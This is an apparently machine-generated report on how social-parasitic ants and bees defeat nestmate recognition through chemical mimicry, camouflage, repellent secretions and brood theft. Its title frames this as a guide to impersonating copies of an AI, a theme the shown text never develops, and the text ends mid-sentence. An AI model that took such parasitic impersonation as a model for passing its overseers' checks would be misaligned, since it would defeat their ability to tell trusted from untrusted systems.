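# Social parasites that exploit nestmate recognition in ants and bees, and what they suggest about impersonating AI copies

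## How ants and bees tell nestmates from strangers

Ants, honeybees, bumblebees and many wasps live in colonies that keep their brood, and often a store of food, in a defended nest. Workers protect both by telling members of their colony from outsiders, an ability biologists call nestmate recognition. They do this mainly by smell. Members of a colony share a blend of waxy compounds on the surface of their bodies. A worker learns this blend early in life and later threatens, bites or stings insects whose blend differs too much from it.

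A social parasite is an animal that lives off the labour or brood care of a colony it does not belong to. Some ants, bees, wasps and beetles live this way, and all of them face the same odour check when they enter a nest. They pass it by exploiting particular steps in how the colony's odour arises and how workers learn it, so the report explains those steps first.

### A shared odour

The compounds that mark nestmates are cuticular hydrocarbons (CHCs), chains of carbon and hydrogen, mostly 20 to 40 carbon atoms long, that coat the insect's cuticle, or outer skin. A blend can contain up to about 150 compounds, according to Sprenger, Gerbes and colleagues (2021) in *Cuticular hydrocarbon profiles differ between ant body parts*. Solitary insects also carry CHCs, because the wax keeps the body from drying out, and the use of CHCs to mark membership probably came later. The two functions depend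 partly on different molecules. Straight-chain alkanes melt only at high temperatures and hold water in well. Alkanes with a methyl side group, and alkenes, which contain a double bond, melt at lower temperatures and hold water in less well, but Sturgis and Gordon (2012), in their review *Nestmate recognition in ants*, regard them as the main candidates for the cues that distinguish species and colonies.

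Species differ in which compounds they carry. Colonies of the same species usually carry the same compounds in different proportions, so an ant that meets a stranger of her own species has to judge ratios. The stranger's odour may also overlap a good deal with her nestmates' odour.

Fat-body tissue and specialised cells near the cuticle make the hydrocarbons from fatty acids. In most ant species studied, colony members then exchange them. Ants store hydrocarbons in the postpharyngeal gland, in the head, and pass them around by trophallaxis (mouth-to-mouth feeding), grooming and contact. In 1979 Crozier and Dix proposed that this mixing gives every member one common blend, the colony odour, an idea known as the gestalt model. Soroker and colleagues tested it in 1994 with radioactively labelled hydrocarbons in the desert ant *Cataglyphis niger*. The label turned up in the glands and on the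 cuticles of nestmates, which *Chemical Ecology and Social Parasitism in Ants* (Lenoir, D'Ettorre and colleagues, 2001) treats as confirmation of the model in that species. *Wax On, Wax Off* (Bos, Grinsted and Holman, 2011) showed that in *Camponotus aethiops* hydrocarbons also pass between ants through the nest soil, without the ants touching, and that this affects whom they recognise.

In practice, though, colony odour is not perfectly uniform. Sprenger and colleagues compared the legs, thorax, abdomen and gland in 17 ant species and found differences between body parts that the simple version of the model does not predict. Workers of *Pachycondyla apicalis* do not feed one another by mouth, groom little, and transfer hydrocarbons only weakly. Lenoir and colleagues suspect such ants rely on individual odours instead.

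Honeybees may depart further from the model. Vernier, Krupp and colleagues (2019), in *The cuticular hydrocarbon profiles of honey bee workers*, marked bees of a single age, put them back in their hive and sampled them over three weeks. The bees' CHC blend changed in a regular sequence as they moved from work inside the nest to foraging, and so did the activity of genes involved in making CHCs. They conclude that a bee develops her colony's odour largely through her own maturation, with some influence from the colony around her, rather than by picking it up from other bees. Residents at the entrance of an unrelated hive rejected only foragers, which had the mature blend.

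### The case for hydrocarbons as the cue

Much of the early evidence was correlational. In *Cataglyphis iberica*, aggression between ants from different colonies correlated with differences in the major CHCs, but those colonies could also have differed in other ways. Experiments that transfer the odour from one body to another better isolate its effect. *Experimental modulation of external microbiome affects nestmate recognition in harvester ants* describes a test in *C. niger* in which researchers isolated hydrocarbons from the postpharyngeal gland and applied them to one of a pair of live ants. The untreated ant then behaved towards its partner as expected if the hydrocarbons marked colony membership. Lenoir and colleagues add that the hydrocarbons, not the other cuticular lipids, produced the effect.

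In 2000, Wagner and colleagues tested harvester ants (*Pogonomyrmex barbatus*) with glass blocks instead of other ants. They coated the blocks with extracts from nestmates or strangers. The ants attacked blocks with a stranger's extract more, and the purified hydrocarbons provoked about as much aggression as the full lipid extract. Because the blocks could not move or fight back, the target's behaviour cannot explain why the ants reacted differently to nestmates' and strangers' extracts.

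The evidence that ants recognise nestmates by their hydrocarbons is therefore strong, and van Zweden and D'Ettorre (2010), in *Nestmate recognition in social insects and the role of hydrocarbons*, extend the case to wasps and termites. Other cues may also play a role, since exposure to airborne compounds from the nest makes *Camponotus fellah* less aggressive towards strangers. Sturgis and Gordon warn that statistical comparison of odour profiles can only narrow the list of candidate compounds, which researchers must then test on live insects.

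The honeybee evidence is weaker. Breed and colleagues argued in 2004 that fatty acids matter more to honeybees than hydrocarbons do, and Châline (2005) still called the role of hydrocarbons controversial. Dani, Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Nestmate Recognition Cues in the Honey Bee*, added pure compounds to live bees and found that, in all but one comparison, other bees attacked those with extra alkenes more than those with extra alkanes. This shows that surplus alkenes disturb recognition, but not that bees normally rely on alkenes alone. A 2025 review, *The Pheromone Landscape of Apis mellifera*, nevertheless names alkenes as the most important part of the profile for recognition. Some of the cue may come from outside the bee's body. *Is the Salivary Gland Associated with Honey Bee Recognition Compounds* cites work by Downs and Ratnieks in which hive guards appeared to use only environmental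 odours. It also cites a proposal by Breed that inherited compounds, comb wax and outside scents, such as those of flowers, act together.

### Learning the template

A worker judges another insect's odour by comparing it with a template, an internal representation, somewhere in the nervous system, of what a nestmate smells like. Ants acquire this template largely by experience. In an experiment reported in *Role of early experience in ant enslavement*, workers of the ant *T. unifasciatus* spent their first ten days of adult life with workers of a slave-making species, *M. ravouxi*. They then met either one of these familiar parasites or an unfamiliar sister for ten minutes. They made on average 14.3 aggressive acts against the sister and 0.3 against the parasite, and groomed the parasite for 16.5 seconds and the sister for 0.4.

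Learning may start before adulthood. Signorotti, Jaisson and d'Ettorre (2014), in *Larval memory affects adult nest-mate recognition in the ant Aphaenogaster senilis*, report that an ant's experience as a larva influences whom it accepts later. Insects can also learn an odour from the nest itself. In *Changes in the Hydrocarbon Proportions of Colony Odor*, paper-wasp workers from nests that a parasitic usurper had occupied attacked usurpers about 3 times per test, compared with 27 times for their sisters from control nests, probably because the usurper had marked the nest and the young wasps had learned her odour from it. Some responses seem to need no learning. Moore and Liebig (2024), in *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, found that workers accepted eggs from highly fertile queens whether or not they had met such eggs before.

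When the worker later meets another insect, she touches it with her antennae or smells it from close by; *C. floridanus* can recognise a stranger from one centimetre away. The odour need not match her template exactly. Aggression tends to rise with the difference between the two, and how much difference workers tolerate can change with circumstances. Honeybees tolerate visitors from neighbouring hives when nectar is plentiful and kill them when it is scarce, as theory would predict if workers weigh the harm of admitting a stranger against the harm of attacking a nestmate.

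Whether a parasite is accepted depends heavily on which differences workers react to. A worker might look for compounds that every nestmate should have, and reject an insect that lacks them. Van Zweden and D'Ettorre proposed an alternative, the "undesirable-present" model, in which workers have grown used to their own colony's odour and react only to something foreign or excessive. Under this model, workers would not react to an insect with hardly any odour.

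### Why workers have to keep learning

A colony's odour changes over time as diet, season, nest material and the genetic make-up of the workforce alter the proportions of its compounds. A worker who kept the template from her first days would eventually fail to recognise her own nestmates, so adults have to update it.

In *Tolerance toward foreigners in ants requires chronic exposure for establishment* (March 2026), Bailly, Rossi and colleagues measured how far this updating reaches in the clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*. The species reproduces asexually, so experimenters can assemble colonies from known genotypes. The researchers placed young ants in colonies of a foreign genotype that would normally have attacked them as adults. After a month, according to Rockefeller University's *How ants distinguish friend from foe*, the newcomers chemically resembled the foster colony and showed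 no aggression towards its members. Isolation reversed these changes, with aggression returning after two weeks according to the paper's abstract, or about one week according to the university's account. Occasional meetings maintained existing tolerance for over a month, but meetings on the same sparse schedule did not create it.

Relearning can also turn old nestmates into strangers. *Colony Fusion in a Parthenogenetic Ant, Pristomyrmex punctatus* describes ants from different colonies that had merged. On the experiment's aggression scale, aggression between merged ants and their new partners' original colony fell from 1.93 before the merger to 1.17 in dry conditions and 1.29 in moist conditions. Aggression between merged ants and their own former colony rose to 0.68 in dry conditions and 0.81 in moist conditions, both significantly above zero. Either side could start these fights, so a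 change in the merged ants' odour may explain part of the hostility, alongside a change in what they remembered.

Researchers still disagree about where in the nervous system the template sits. Some place it in the higher centres of the brain, as a memory linking odours with experiences. Others place it in the antennae or the first relay behind them, where constant exposure would dull the response to the home odour and leave the ant alert to anything else. Bey, Alex and colleagues (2026) offer some support for the second view in *Exposure to non-nestmate odors changes the odorant receptor profile*. They exposed leaf-cutting ants to a foreign CHC extract for three days and then measured the activity of odour-receptor genes in the antennae. Of 435 such genes, 52 differed in activity between untreated ants from two colonies, but only six or seven differed after both colonies had been exposed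 to the same foreign odour. Aggression fell clearly towards the odour of another species, but for strangers of the same species the effect depended on which colony the ants came from. The genetic comparison covered only two colonies, so the finding is suggestive at best.

### Why almost any colony accepts a callow

A newly emerged adult, or callow, carries few CHCs because insects stop making hydrocarbons around each moult and start again soon afterwards. According to Lenoir and colleagues, workers of the ants *Manica rubida* and *Formica selysi* carried 0.15 and 0.12 micrograms of hydrocarbon per milligram of body weight five hours after emergence, and 0.3 and 0.22 at 48 hours. The amounts levelled off at 0.6 in both species after a month. The postpharyngeal gland also fills. In *C. niger* it holds 1.2 micrograms at emergence, 4 after a day, 15.8 after a week and up to 28 in a mature worker.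 *Nestmate Recognition in Social Insects* gives the time a callow takes to acquire an adult profile as about 20 days in the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis*, four in the bumblebee *Bombus terrestris* and three in *Polistes* paper wasps.

During this period an experimenter can move the callow to another colony, even one of a different species, and the residents usually leave it alone. The callow makes its own hydrocarbons, takes up those of its new companions and learns their odour. Its own odour and its memory of the colony's odour are thus both forming at the same time, and several parasites depend on this.

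Workers are usually thought to accept callows (newly emerged adults) because callows have almost no odour to reject, but this explanation may be incomplete. Callows of some ants might also produce a secretion that attracts or calms adults, though the chemical evidence is thin. In *Testing learning as alternative to the blank slate hypothesis*, Rueppell, De Jong and colleagues (2025) tested whether older honeybee workers instead learn the faint odour of callows as a normal part of the colony, since new bees emerge all the time. They let some bees mature for three weeks in colonies where no new workers emerged, then presented them with a newly emerged bee from elsewhere. These bees were not significantly more aggressive to her than bees from ordinary colonies. That counts against the learning idea, but Rueppell and colleagues concede that their bees may have learned the odour during their own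 emergence, and that nobody has yet run the decisive test. That test would require stripping the hydrocarbons from a live insect, which is hard to do.

"Blank" may also be too strong a word for a young honeybee. In one colony, the compounds that Vernier and colleagues measured totaled about 29 micrograms on a bee one day after her return to the hive and 36 on a forager. In another colony, the totals were 42 and 71. The composition changed more than the total did. One unsaturated hydrocarbon, tritriacontadiene, rose roughly sixfold in both colonies. If guards attend mainly to a few such compounds, a young bee could get past them while carrying a fair amount of wax.

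### Membership and kinship

Most colonies are families, so an odour check usually keeps relatives in and non-relatives out. Van Zweden and D'Ettorre still distinguish kin recognition, which would assess how closely related another insect is, from nestmate recognition, which sorts it into member or non-member. Mixed colonies show the difference, because unrelated ants live in them as nestmates. Newly emerged adults of *M. rubida* and *F. selysi*, ants of different genera, grow up peacefully if an experimenter puts them together, and each species acquires hydrocarbons from the other. In nature, unrelated colonies of *Leptothorax nylanderi* fight, merge and live together when nest sites run short in summer.

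The clonal raider ants show a limit to this. Individuals that had lived apart from their kin since the egg stage still accepted ants of their own genotype, which suggests that some other standard persists beneath the learned colony odour. That standard did not stop them from treating genetic strangers as nestmates. This weakness matters most to a parasite, which can acquire the marks of membership without being related to anyone in the nest.

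### The parasites and their disguises

In 2001, Lenoir and colleagues counted about 220 parasites among more than 10,000 known ant species. Taxonomists have since described more ant species, including more parasites. The parasites differ in how long they need the host and what they take from it.

- A temporary social parasite needs the host only to found her colony. The queen enters a foreign nest, the host queen dies, and the host workers rear the invader's brood until her own workers have replaced them.
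- A slave-making ant also starts in a foreign nest, but her workers keep raiding other colonies for brood, which grows up to work for the parasites. Some biologists object to a name taken from human slavery; *dulotic ant* is an older technical alternative.
- An inquiline lives permanently in the host colony and does not raid. In the extreme form she produces only males and new queens, and the host queen stays alive and goes on supplying workers.
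- A cuckoo bumblebee has no worker caste. The female enters the nest of another bumblebee species, whose workers raise her young.
- A myrmecophile is an animal of another kind, such as a beetle or a cockroach, that lives with ants.

Social parasites use three disguises against the host's odour check, which differ in where the parasite's odour comes from and how much of it there is. In chemical mimicry, the parasite makes compounds that resemble the host's. In chemical camouflage, it takes them from the host or the nest by grooming, feeding or contact. In chemical insignificance, it carries so few recognition compounds that hosts find little to reject. Usage varies, and Lenoir and colleagues treat camouflage as a form of mimicry in a broad sense. A parasite that makes matching compounds may look the same in the laboratory as one that has picked them up from its host, so researchers have to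 isolate the parasite from its host, or trace labelled compounds, to tell which it is.

A parasite that matches one colony can still be recognised as a stranger in another, however it acquired the match. *Chemical disguise of myrmecophilous cockroaches* reports on cockroaches that live with leaf-cutting ants. Workers from the cockroach's own host colony were peaceful towards it, workers from other colonies of the same species were less peaceful, and ants of another genus attacked it most. After 48 hours, 17 of 22 cockroaches were alive among their own hosts, compared with 9 of 23 among workers from other colonies of the same species.

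*Nestmate Recognition in Social Insects* uses "chemical insignificance" for insects with no cuticular hydrocarbons (CHCs), insects with too little for the host to detect, and insects with plenty of hydrocarbons but few of the kind used for recognition. The parasitic hornet *Vespa dybowskii* is in the last group because methyl-branched compounds, which hornets use for recognition, make up less than 1% of its profile but 41% of its host's. How little a parasite must carry to go unnoticed depends on how sensitive its host is. Paper wasps reacted to a lure with a third of one wasp's surface extract as if it carried only solvent, but became aggressive at two thirds. The ant *A. senilis* can detect one ten-thousandth of what a single worker carries, so a reduced load should conceal a parasite less well from ants than from wasps, although ants may not attack everything they detect.

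A parasite with a thin coat of wax risks drying out. Many parasites seem to compensate with a higher share of straight-chain alkanes, which waterproof well but carry little information about colony membership. A faint odour does not guarantee safe entry, either. Hosts regularly attack the invading queens of *Polyergus*, the Amazon ants, even though some of these queens carry virtually no hydrocarbons. The hosts must therefore notice them by some other sign, perhaps by touch.

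## Amazon ants: a queen that takes over a colony and workers that steal brood

The Amazon ants, genus *Polyergus*, depend on ants of the related genus *Formica* throughout their lives. *Polyergus* workers raid other nests and leave the foraging, feeding and brood care to *Formica* workers. A young *Polyergus* queen cannot found a colony alone. *Host queen killing by a slave-maker ant queen* (Johnson, Topoff and colleagues, 2002) reports that newly mated queens of the North American species *P. breviceps* died within 10 to 15 days in the laboratory without host workers.

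A queen gets her first workers by taking over a *Formica* nest, where she has to win the acceptance of adults that already have a template. Her own workers later steal pupae from other *Formica* nests, and those pupae form their template after the theft.

### Entering the nest

Young *P. breviceps* queens often mate while running alongside a raiding column from their own nest, and they apparently use the raid to find a host colony. By the time a queen reaches the raided nest, the raiders have nearly finished and are heading home. She goes in alone, and the resident workers attack her.

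The young queen carries very little odour at this point. In *Chemical disguise by the queen of the slave-making ant Polyergus rufescens*, Errard and d'Ettorre found only traces of hydrocarbons on young queens of the European species *P. rufescens*, and Lenoir and colleagues report the same for virgin and newly mated queens. They regard this as chemical insignificance and think it keeps the hosts from attacking with full force. Queens of another parasite, *Formica pressilabris*, may benefit more from a similar lack of odour. They lie at the entrance of a host nest in the posture of a pupa, and the host workers carry them inside.

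The *Polyergus* queen has to reach the resident queen quickly. When Johnson and colleagues put *P. breviceps* queens with established queens of the host *Formica gnava*, the attack began after about half a minute on average and lasted about 19 minutes. The host queens ran away or wriggled underneath the attacker, but did not strike back. In *P. rufescens* and *P. breviceps*, the invader bites the host queen repeatedly and licks her body at length. Johnson, Vander Meer and Lavine note in *Changes in the cuticular hydrocarbon profile of the slave-maker ant queen* that host workers begin to groom the *P. breviceps* queen only after her attack has ended. This abrupt change in the workers' behavior led the researchers to look for a chemical change in the queen.

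### The host queen's odour

Errard and d'Ettorre compared the hydrocarbons of *P. rufescens* queens before and after adoption with those of *Formica cunicularia* queens, including queens the parasites had killed. The young parasites carried only traces of hydrocarbons before adoption, but afterwards their profile was much closer to that of an ordinary *F. cunicularia* queen. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that the parasite acquires this profile by licking hydrocarbons off the dead queen, taking them into the postpharyngeal gland in her own head and spreading them over her body as she grooms.

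Comparing the profiles cannot establish that route by itself. An adopted queen lives among host workers that groom her, so she could also acquire host hydrocarbons from them. Errard and d'Ettorre left open whether the queen had taken the compounds or made them.

Experiments on acceptance point more directly to the host queen. Host workers are more likely to adopt a *Polyergus* queen that has killed a queen of their own species than one that has attacked a queen of another *Formica* species or no queen at all. If she gets no chance to kill a host queen, the workers tend to kill her. Lenoir and colleagues report that invaders gain acceptance more easily in colonies with a queen than in queenless ones, even though a queenless colony has no rival to fight. Their explanation is that only a colony with a queen can supply the invader with the chemicals of a mature queen.

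In 1993 Topoff and Zimmerli tested the effect of those chemicals without a fight. They killed *Formica* queens by freezing, thawed them and gave them to *P. breviceps* queens, which bit and licked the bodies as if they were alive. Host workers then accepted the parasites, so contact with a dead queen's body is enough. The best explanation is that the parasite acquires the host queen's odour, although a stricter test would be to apply a host queen's extract to a parasite that had never touched her.

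*P. breviceps* queens are also selective about whom they attack. Johnson and colleagues offered them *F. gnava* queens at different stages of colony founding:

| *F. gnava* queen | Trials | Trials with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Established queen, alone | 15 | 15 |
| Newly mated, alone | 20 | 0 |
| Newly mated, with brood and young workers from another colony | 12 | 0 |
| With her own eggs, larvae, pupae and first workers, up to day 65 after mating | 40 | 0 |
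| With her own brood and workers, day 204 | 4 | 4 |

Tests between day 65 and day 190 produced no attacks either. Ignoring young queens makes sense for the parasite, because a queen that has just mated has no workforce to take over. But the parasites attacked established queens that were alone and ignored young queens surrounded by offspring, so workers and brood were not the trigger. The queens' CHCs do not explain the choice either, since the profiles of newly mated and established queens clustered together and the total amounts did not differ. Johnson and colleagues suspect some other compound that reflects a queen's fertility, or a cue of another kind. If it is a compound on the queen's surface, the parasite may pick it up along with the hydrocarbons, which could help explain why workers accept the parasite. The exact timing is uncertain, because only four *P. breviceps* queens were still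 alive for the tests on day 204.

### Does the secretion calm the workers or drive them away?

The invading queen has to survive among workers that recognise her as foreign until the host queen is dead. A secretion from the enlarged Dufour's gland in her abdomen reduces their attacks, but researchers disagree about how.

Topoff and colleagues argued in 1988 that the secretion of *P. breviceps* appeases the host workers. They could not stop a live *Polyergus* queen from releasing her secretion during a test, so they used harvester ants, which *Formica* workers normally attack. They crushed glands from *Polyergus* queens in water, dipped a harvester ant in one extract and put it in a dish with three *Formica* workers for three minutes. The workers attacked ants treated with Dufour's gland extract for an average of 53 seconds, compared with 144 seconds for ants dipped in plain water and 137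 and 132 seconds for ants treated with extracts of two other abdominal glands.

Mori, Grasso and Visicchio (2000), in *Colony founding in Polyergus rufescens*, obtained a similar result in the European species. They daubed *Formica rufibarbis* workers with extracts from five glands and put them into fragments of *F. cunicularia* colonies. Only the Dufour's gland extract sharply reduced the residents' attacks, and Mori and colleagues also concluded that it appeased them.

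Both experiments counted attacks. Workers attack less whether they have calmed down or want to get away from the smell, so neither result shows which explanation is right.

Chemical analysis of the gland made a more specific test possible. An early analysis of the *P. rufescens* gland had found only hydrocarbons and terpenoids. Turillazzi, Mori and colleagues (2000), in *Dufour's gland contents of queens of the slave-making ant Polyergus rufescens*, then found a mixture of esters, more than 80% of which was a single compound they identified as decyl isobutyrate. According to Lenoir and colleagues, the compound was actually decyl butanoate, which has the same atoms in a slightly different arrangement. D'Ettorre and colleagues found that decyl butanoate makes up about 80% of the secretion.

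D'Ettorre's group made a synthetic version of the queen's secretion and confirmed that it reduced aggression in *F. cunicularia*. They then offered starved host workers droplets of honey with decyl butanoate on them, and the workers would not drink. The workers did drink when the droplets carried only the solvent, octadecyl butanoate (the main ester in the gland of *Polyergus* workers), or even limonene, which is reputed to repel ants. They were therefore responding to decyl butanoate in particular, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it merely calms ants. However, their response to it on honey may differ from their response during a fight in a nest.

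Tsuneoka and Akino (2009), in *Repellent effect on host Formica workers of queen Dufour's gland secretion*, came closer to the natural situation by testing the Japanese species *P. samurai* and its host *F. japonica*. As in the earlier work, the gland extract reduced attacks on an intruder. It also made host workers retreat, which appeasement would not predict. They backed away from a glass dummy coated with the extract, took longer to cross a barrier treated with it, and drew back more often from nestmates treated with it.

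The evidence therefore favours a repellent in *P. rufescens* and *P. samurai*. The 1988 experiment does not settle the question for *P. breviceps*, because it measured only how long the attacks lasted.

A repellent raises a further problem, because host workers have to approach and groom the parasite queen soon after she kills the host queen. She may partly solve it by leaving much of the secretion on her victim. Tsuneoka and Akino found that the chemicals on the bodies of killed host queens were almost identical to the contents of the parasite's gland. She also appears to need the secretion only for the takeover, since in *P. breviceps* the gland shrinks soon after the colony adopts her. A similar change occurs in the unrelated slave-maker *Rossomyrmex minuchae*, where tetradecanal is a major product of the young queen's gland but almost disappears once the hosts have adopted her. Its effect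 on the hosts was still untested when Lenoir and colleagues reported this.

If the secretion repels the workers, it keeps them away long enough for the queen to acquire the odour that will change their response. Until then they still treat her as a stranger, because the secretion does not make her seem like a member of the colony.

### Stealing workers before they have learned their colony

The workers that came with the nest eventually die, and because their queen is dead, no new ones replace them, so the *Polyergus* workers have to bring in more. According to Topoff and Greenberg, in *The Role of the Mandibular Glands*, a swarm of raiders enters a *Formica* nest, disperses the adult workers and the queen, and carries off the pupae. Some of the pupae complete their development in the raiders' nest, and the workers that emerge forage, feed the colony and defend the nest as permanent members.

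The age of the stolen brood matters because an adult *Formica* worker already has a template from her own colony and would fight the raiders. A stolen pupa emerges as a callow among *Polyergus* workers and older captives, takes up their hydrocarbons and forms her template on their odour, much as the *T. unifasciatus* workers kept with a slave-maker did. Any odours she remembers from her time as a larva evidently do not stop her from working for the colony that took her.

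The odour they learn can be quite varied. Torres and Tsutsui (2016), in *The Effect of Social Parasitism by Polyergus breviceps*, compared free-living colonies of *Formica altipetens* with groups of the same species living in *P. breviceps* nests. The captives were more diverse genetically and chemically, probably because the raiders take pupae from several neighbouring colonies in a season, so that ants that would otherwise have been enemies grow up together as nestmates.

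Such mixing does not always work. The slave-maker *Harpagoxenus sublaevis* sometimes holds captives of several species, whose hydrocarbons may differ too much for the nest to have a common odour. Lenoir and colleagues describe recognition errors and fighting among the captives in these colonies.

### The odour of the raiders

*Polyergus* workers also come to smell like their hosts. According to Lenoir and colleagues, *P. samurai* parasites make little or none of their own species' hydrocarbons and get hydrocarbons from their captives.

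D'Ettorre took *P. rufescens* cocoons from a single colony and gave them to different *Formica* species to raise. The adults that emerged had hydrocarbon profiles matching those of the species that reared them. Because the cocoons came from the same colony, inherited differences are an unlikely explanation, and Lenoir and colleagues interpret the result as chemical camouflage. The data were unpublished when their review reported them, and its text and figure name partly different rearing species, so the details need some caution.

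Camouflage probably explains only part of the resemblance. *Discriminatory abilities of facultative slave-making ants and their slaves*, a 2016 study of a different slave-maker, cites later work by D'Ettorre and colleagues showing that the innate blend of *P. rufescens* resembles that of its most common host. A young *Polyergus* worker may therefore start with a roughly suitable odour and adjust it to the ants around her. *Genetic and chemical divergence among host races of a socially parasitic ant* likewise allows for both mimicry and camouflage in *Polyergus* workers, and adds that the resemblance may weaken the hosts' resistance during raids.

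The captives change less completely. *Formica* workers in *P. rufescens* nests tend to lose the odour of their original colony without fully taking on that of *Polyergus*, and chemists can still tell parasites from hosts in slave-maker colonies. Captives can learn to accept a foreign odour, so it is unclear why the parasites resemble their hosts at all. *Discriminatory abilities* suggests that ants may have a limited capacity to form an accurate template for several odours at once, which would favour parasites that add little variety to the nest's odours. The resemblance might also be a by-product of ants grooming and feeding one another.

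### Raids with alarm signals

In *Chemical communication and 'propaganda' in slave-maker ants*, Regnier and Wilson (1971) studied two North American slave-makers of the *Formica sanguinea* group, *F. pergandei* and *F. subintegra*. Their workers follow odour trails to the nests they raid. With artificial trails made from body extracts, the researchers could lead columns of workers to chosen colonies and start raids there.

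Workers of both species have greatly enlarged Dufour's glands containing large quantities of three acetates (decyl, dodecyl and tetradecyl acetate), which they discharge at the defenders during a raid. The acetates act as a strong, persistent alarm signal that attracts more slave-makers to the spot and makes the defenders panic and scatter. Regnier and Wilson called them "propaganda" substances because they confuse the colony under attack.

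Other parasites also use chemicals against their hosts. The thief ant *Diplorhoptrum fugax* releases an alkaloid from its poison gland that makes nurse ants abandon their brood, which it then carries off. *H. sublaevis* uses Dufour's gland substances when it takes over nests of *Leptothorax acervorum*. Queens of the temporary parasite *Bothriomyrmex syrius* carry a ketone that their *Tapinoma* hosts use as an alarm pheromone, though how it helps them get in is still unclear. The North American results may not apply to the whole *sanguinea* group. The European *F. sanguinea* also has acetates in its Dufour's gland, but when Lenoir and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had tested what they do.

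None of these substances has to resemble a nestmate's odour. A defender that flees from an acetate may have correctly identified the raider as an enemy, but she no longer protects the brood. The repellent of a *Polyergus* queen has a similar effect, but the queen has to stay in the nest and live among the workers she has driven back, so she also needs their colony's odour. Raiders of the *sanguinea* group can leave with the pupae, which emerge in the raiders' nest and learn its odour there.

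### Forged membership and a captured standard

*Polyergus* exploits both the odour and the template that workers compare it with. When a queen takes over a nest, the adult workers there have already learned their own colony's odour. She kills their queen and uses compounds taken from her to bring her own odour close enough to the one they learned. She is an impostor in the ordinary sense, because the workers' template is correct and she changes her odour to match it.

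A captured worker learns the odour of the raiders' nest as a callow, and the ants she later accepts really do carry it. She matches them correctly, but to a standard she formed in the wrong colony. Her captors do not need to smell like her own species. The hydrocarbon profile of *F. sanguinea* differs from that of its main host, *F. fusca*, and includes compounds that free-living *F. fusca* lack, yet captive *F. fusca* live and work in *F. sanguinea* nests.

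Workers with a stricter sense of their colony's odour might therefore notice flaws in a usurping queen's disguise, but a captive with the same strictness would guard her captors better, because she would more readily attack their enemies, including free-living ants from the nest she was stolen from. To protect captives, a defence would have to act before or while they learn their captors' odour, for instance by keeping pupae out of the raiders' reach or by giving workers a standard of kinship that experience cannot overwrite.

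The distinction probably fades as a usurped colony ages. Adult ants keep updating their template, so the original workers have time to learn the odour of the parasite queen and her first offspring. Any host brood left in the nest emerges in her presence and learns a colony odour that includes hers. A queen that had to steal the right odour on her first day may therefore end up among workers that recognise her own odour as the colony's.

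## Temnothorax slave-makers and the captives that kill their brood

*Polyergus* captives learn the odour of the nest in which they emerge and work for the colony that stole them. Captives of *Temnothorax americanus*, a much smaller slave-maker, also feed their captors and rear their larvae, but they kill many of the young once they pupate. A captive that treats her captors as nestmates may therefore still reject their young.

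Older papers call this species *Protomognathus americanus*. It lives in acorns and hollow twigs in the forests of the eastern United States and takes brood from three related ants, *T. longispinosus*, *T. curvispinosus* and *T. ambiguus*. According to *Species-specific genes under selection characterize the co-evolution of slavemaker and host lifestyles*, a host nest holds about 50 workers on average and a slave-maker nest has only about five parasite workers, which neither forage nor tend brood.

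Unlike a *Polyergus* queen, a *T. americanus* queen founds her colony by driving every adult out of a host nest and keeping only the brood, as *Role of early experience in ant enslavement* describes. She never has to gain acceptance from workers that already have a template, because her first helpers form theirs in her presence. Her own workers do encounter adult hosts when they raid other nests each summer for more brood.

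### An odour with less information in it

A raiding worker enters several host nests, each with its own odour, so closely matching one would help her little at the next. She might do better with an odour that gives any host less to react to. Kleeberg (2016), in *The importance of recognition and aggression*, looked for such an odour in three North American slave-makers, *T. americanus*, *T. duloticus* and *T. pilagens*, and compared them with their three host species. Slave-making evolved more than once in this group, so shared ancestry would be unlikely to explain a feature common to all three parasites.

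Kleeberg and her co-workers sampled young ants three to five days after they emerged in the laboratory. Of these, 372 had emerged in their own colonies and 246 away from any older ants that could have groomed them. Workers of all six species carried the same 36 hydrocarbons in different proportions. The slave-makers had shorter hydrocarbons than the hosts, with a larger share of straight-chain alkanes and a smaller share of methyl-branched ones. They carried as much hydrocarbon in total as the hosts did, so their scent was not simply weaker.

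Straight-chain alkanes carry little information about colony membership, so Kleeberg suggests that the extra ones dilute the more informative methyl-branched compounds and make the parasite harder to classify. Slave-maker workers also carried proportionally less of nine compounds that earlier work had linked to nestmate recognition in *T. longispinosus*. The shorter chains may be a side effect of having more straight-chain alkanes, which pack tightly when long and might make the coat too stiff.

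The abstract published with the study's dataset, *Data from: The influence of slavemaking lifestyle, caste and sex on chemical profiles* (2016), reports the largest effect in workers and little effect in virgin queens. A young *T. americanus* queen has to invade a host nest alone, but she evicts the adults instead of living among them, so she may have less need for a disguise. Her odour could also change after mating. Males showed part of the pattern although they never deal with hosts. Kleeberg thinks their odour changed as a by-product of selection on females.

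Ants that emerged in isolation showed similar differences between parasites and hosts, which suggests that the parasites make this blend themselves rather than pick it up from captives. The support is uneven, however, because the isolated workers included 12 *T. americanus* and 16 *T. duloticus* but just two *T. pilagens*. Only a third of the isolated slave-maker pupae emerged and survived until sampling.

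Hosts can evidently still recognise the slave-makers *T. americanus* and *T. duloticus* as enemies despite the diluted odour. Kleeberg put dead ants into nests of *T. longispinosus* from New York and *T. curvispinosus* from Ohio, and both hosts attacked their local slave-makers more than they attacked strangers of their own species. At best, the diluted odour makes an attack less likely or slower.

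*A chemical level in the coevolutionary arms race* (Brandt, Heinze and colleagues, 2005) had earlier described *T. americanus* as well adapted in principle to its hosts' hydrocarbon profile, but with pronounced differences in the fine-tuning. Kleeberg found the parasite chemically distinct from every host population she tested, except in one small comparison. Both accounts could be right, because a parasite can carry the same compounds as its host in different proportions. Odour differences among the host colonies would make an exact match even harder.

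### Raids with and without a fight

During a raid, *T. americanus* workers rely on a secretion from the Dufour's gland, the abdominal gland that *Polyergus* queens also use, to panic the hosts and hinder an orderly escape. They do not sting, unlike *T. duloticus* workers, whose raids often kill many host workers.

*T. pilagens*, which taxonomists described only in 2014, can manage without either. In 172 trials, Kleeberg and Foitzik placed a *T. pilagens* colony 12 centimetres from a colony of its main host, *T. ambiguus*. The parasites raided the host colony in 43 trials, and in about two thirds of those raids they took adult workers as well as brood. They carried the adults home, set them down on or near the brood pile and went back for more. The colony accepted all the adults, although in a few cases the established captives first threw the newcomers out and the parasites carried them back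 in.

Few slave-makers capture adults, whose recognition templates are already formed, but *T. pilagens* sometimes does. In raids where it took adults, it gained about 69% of the host colony's brood and workers, compared with about 6% of the brood in other raids.

Kleeberg and Foitzik measured the hosts' response in three ways:

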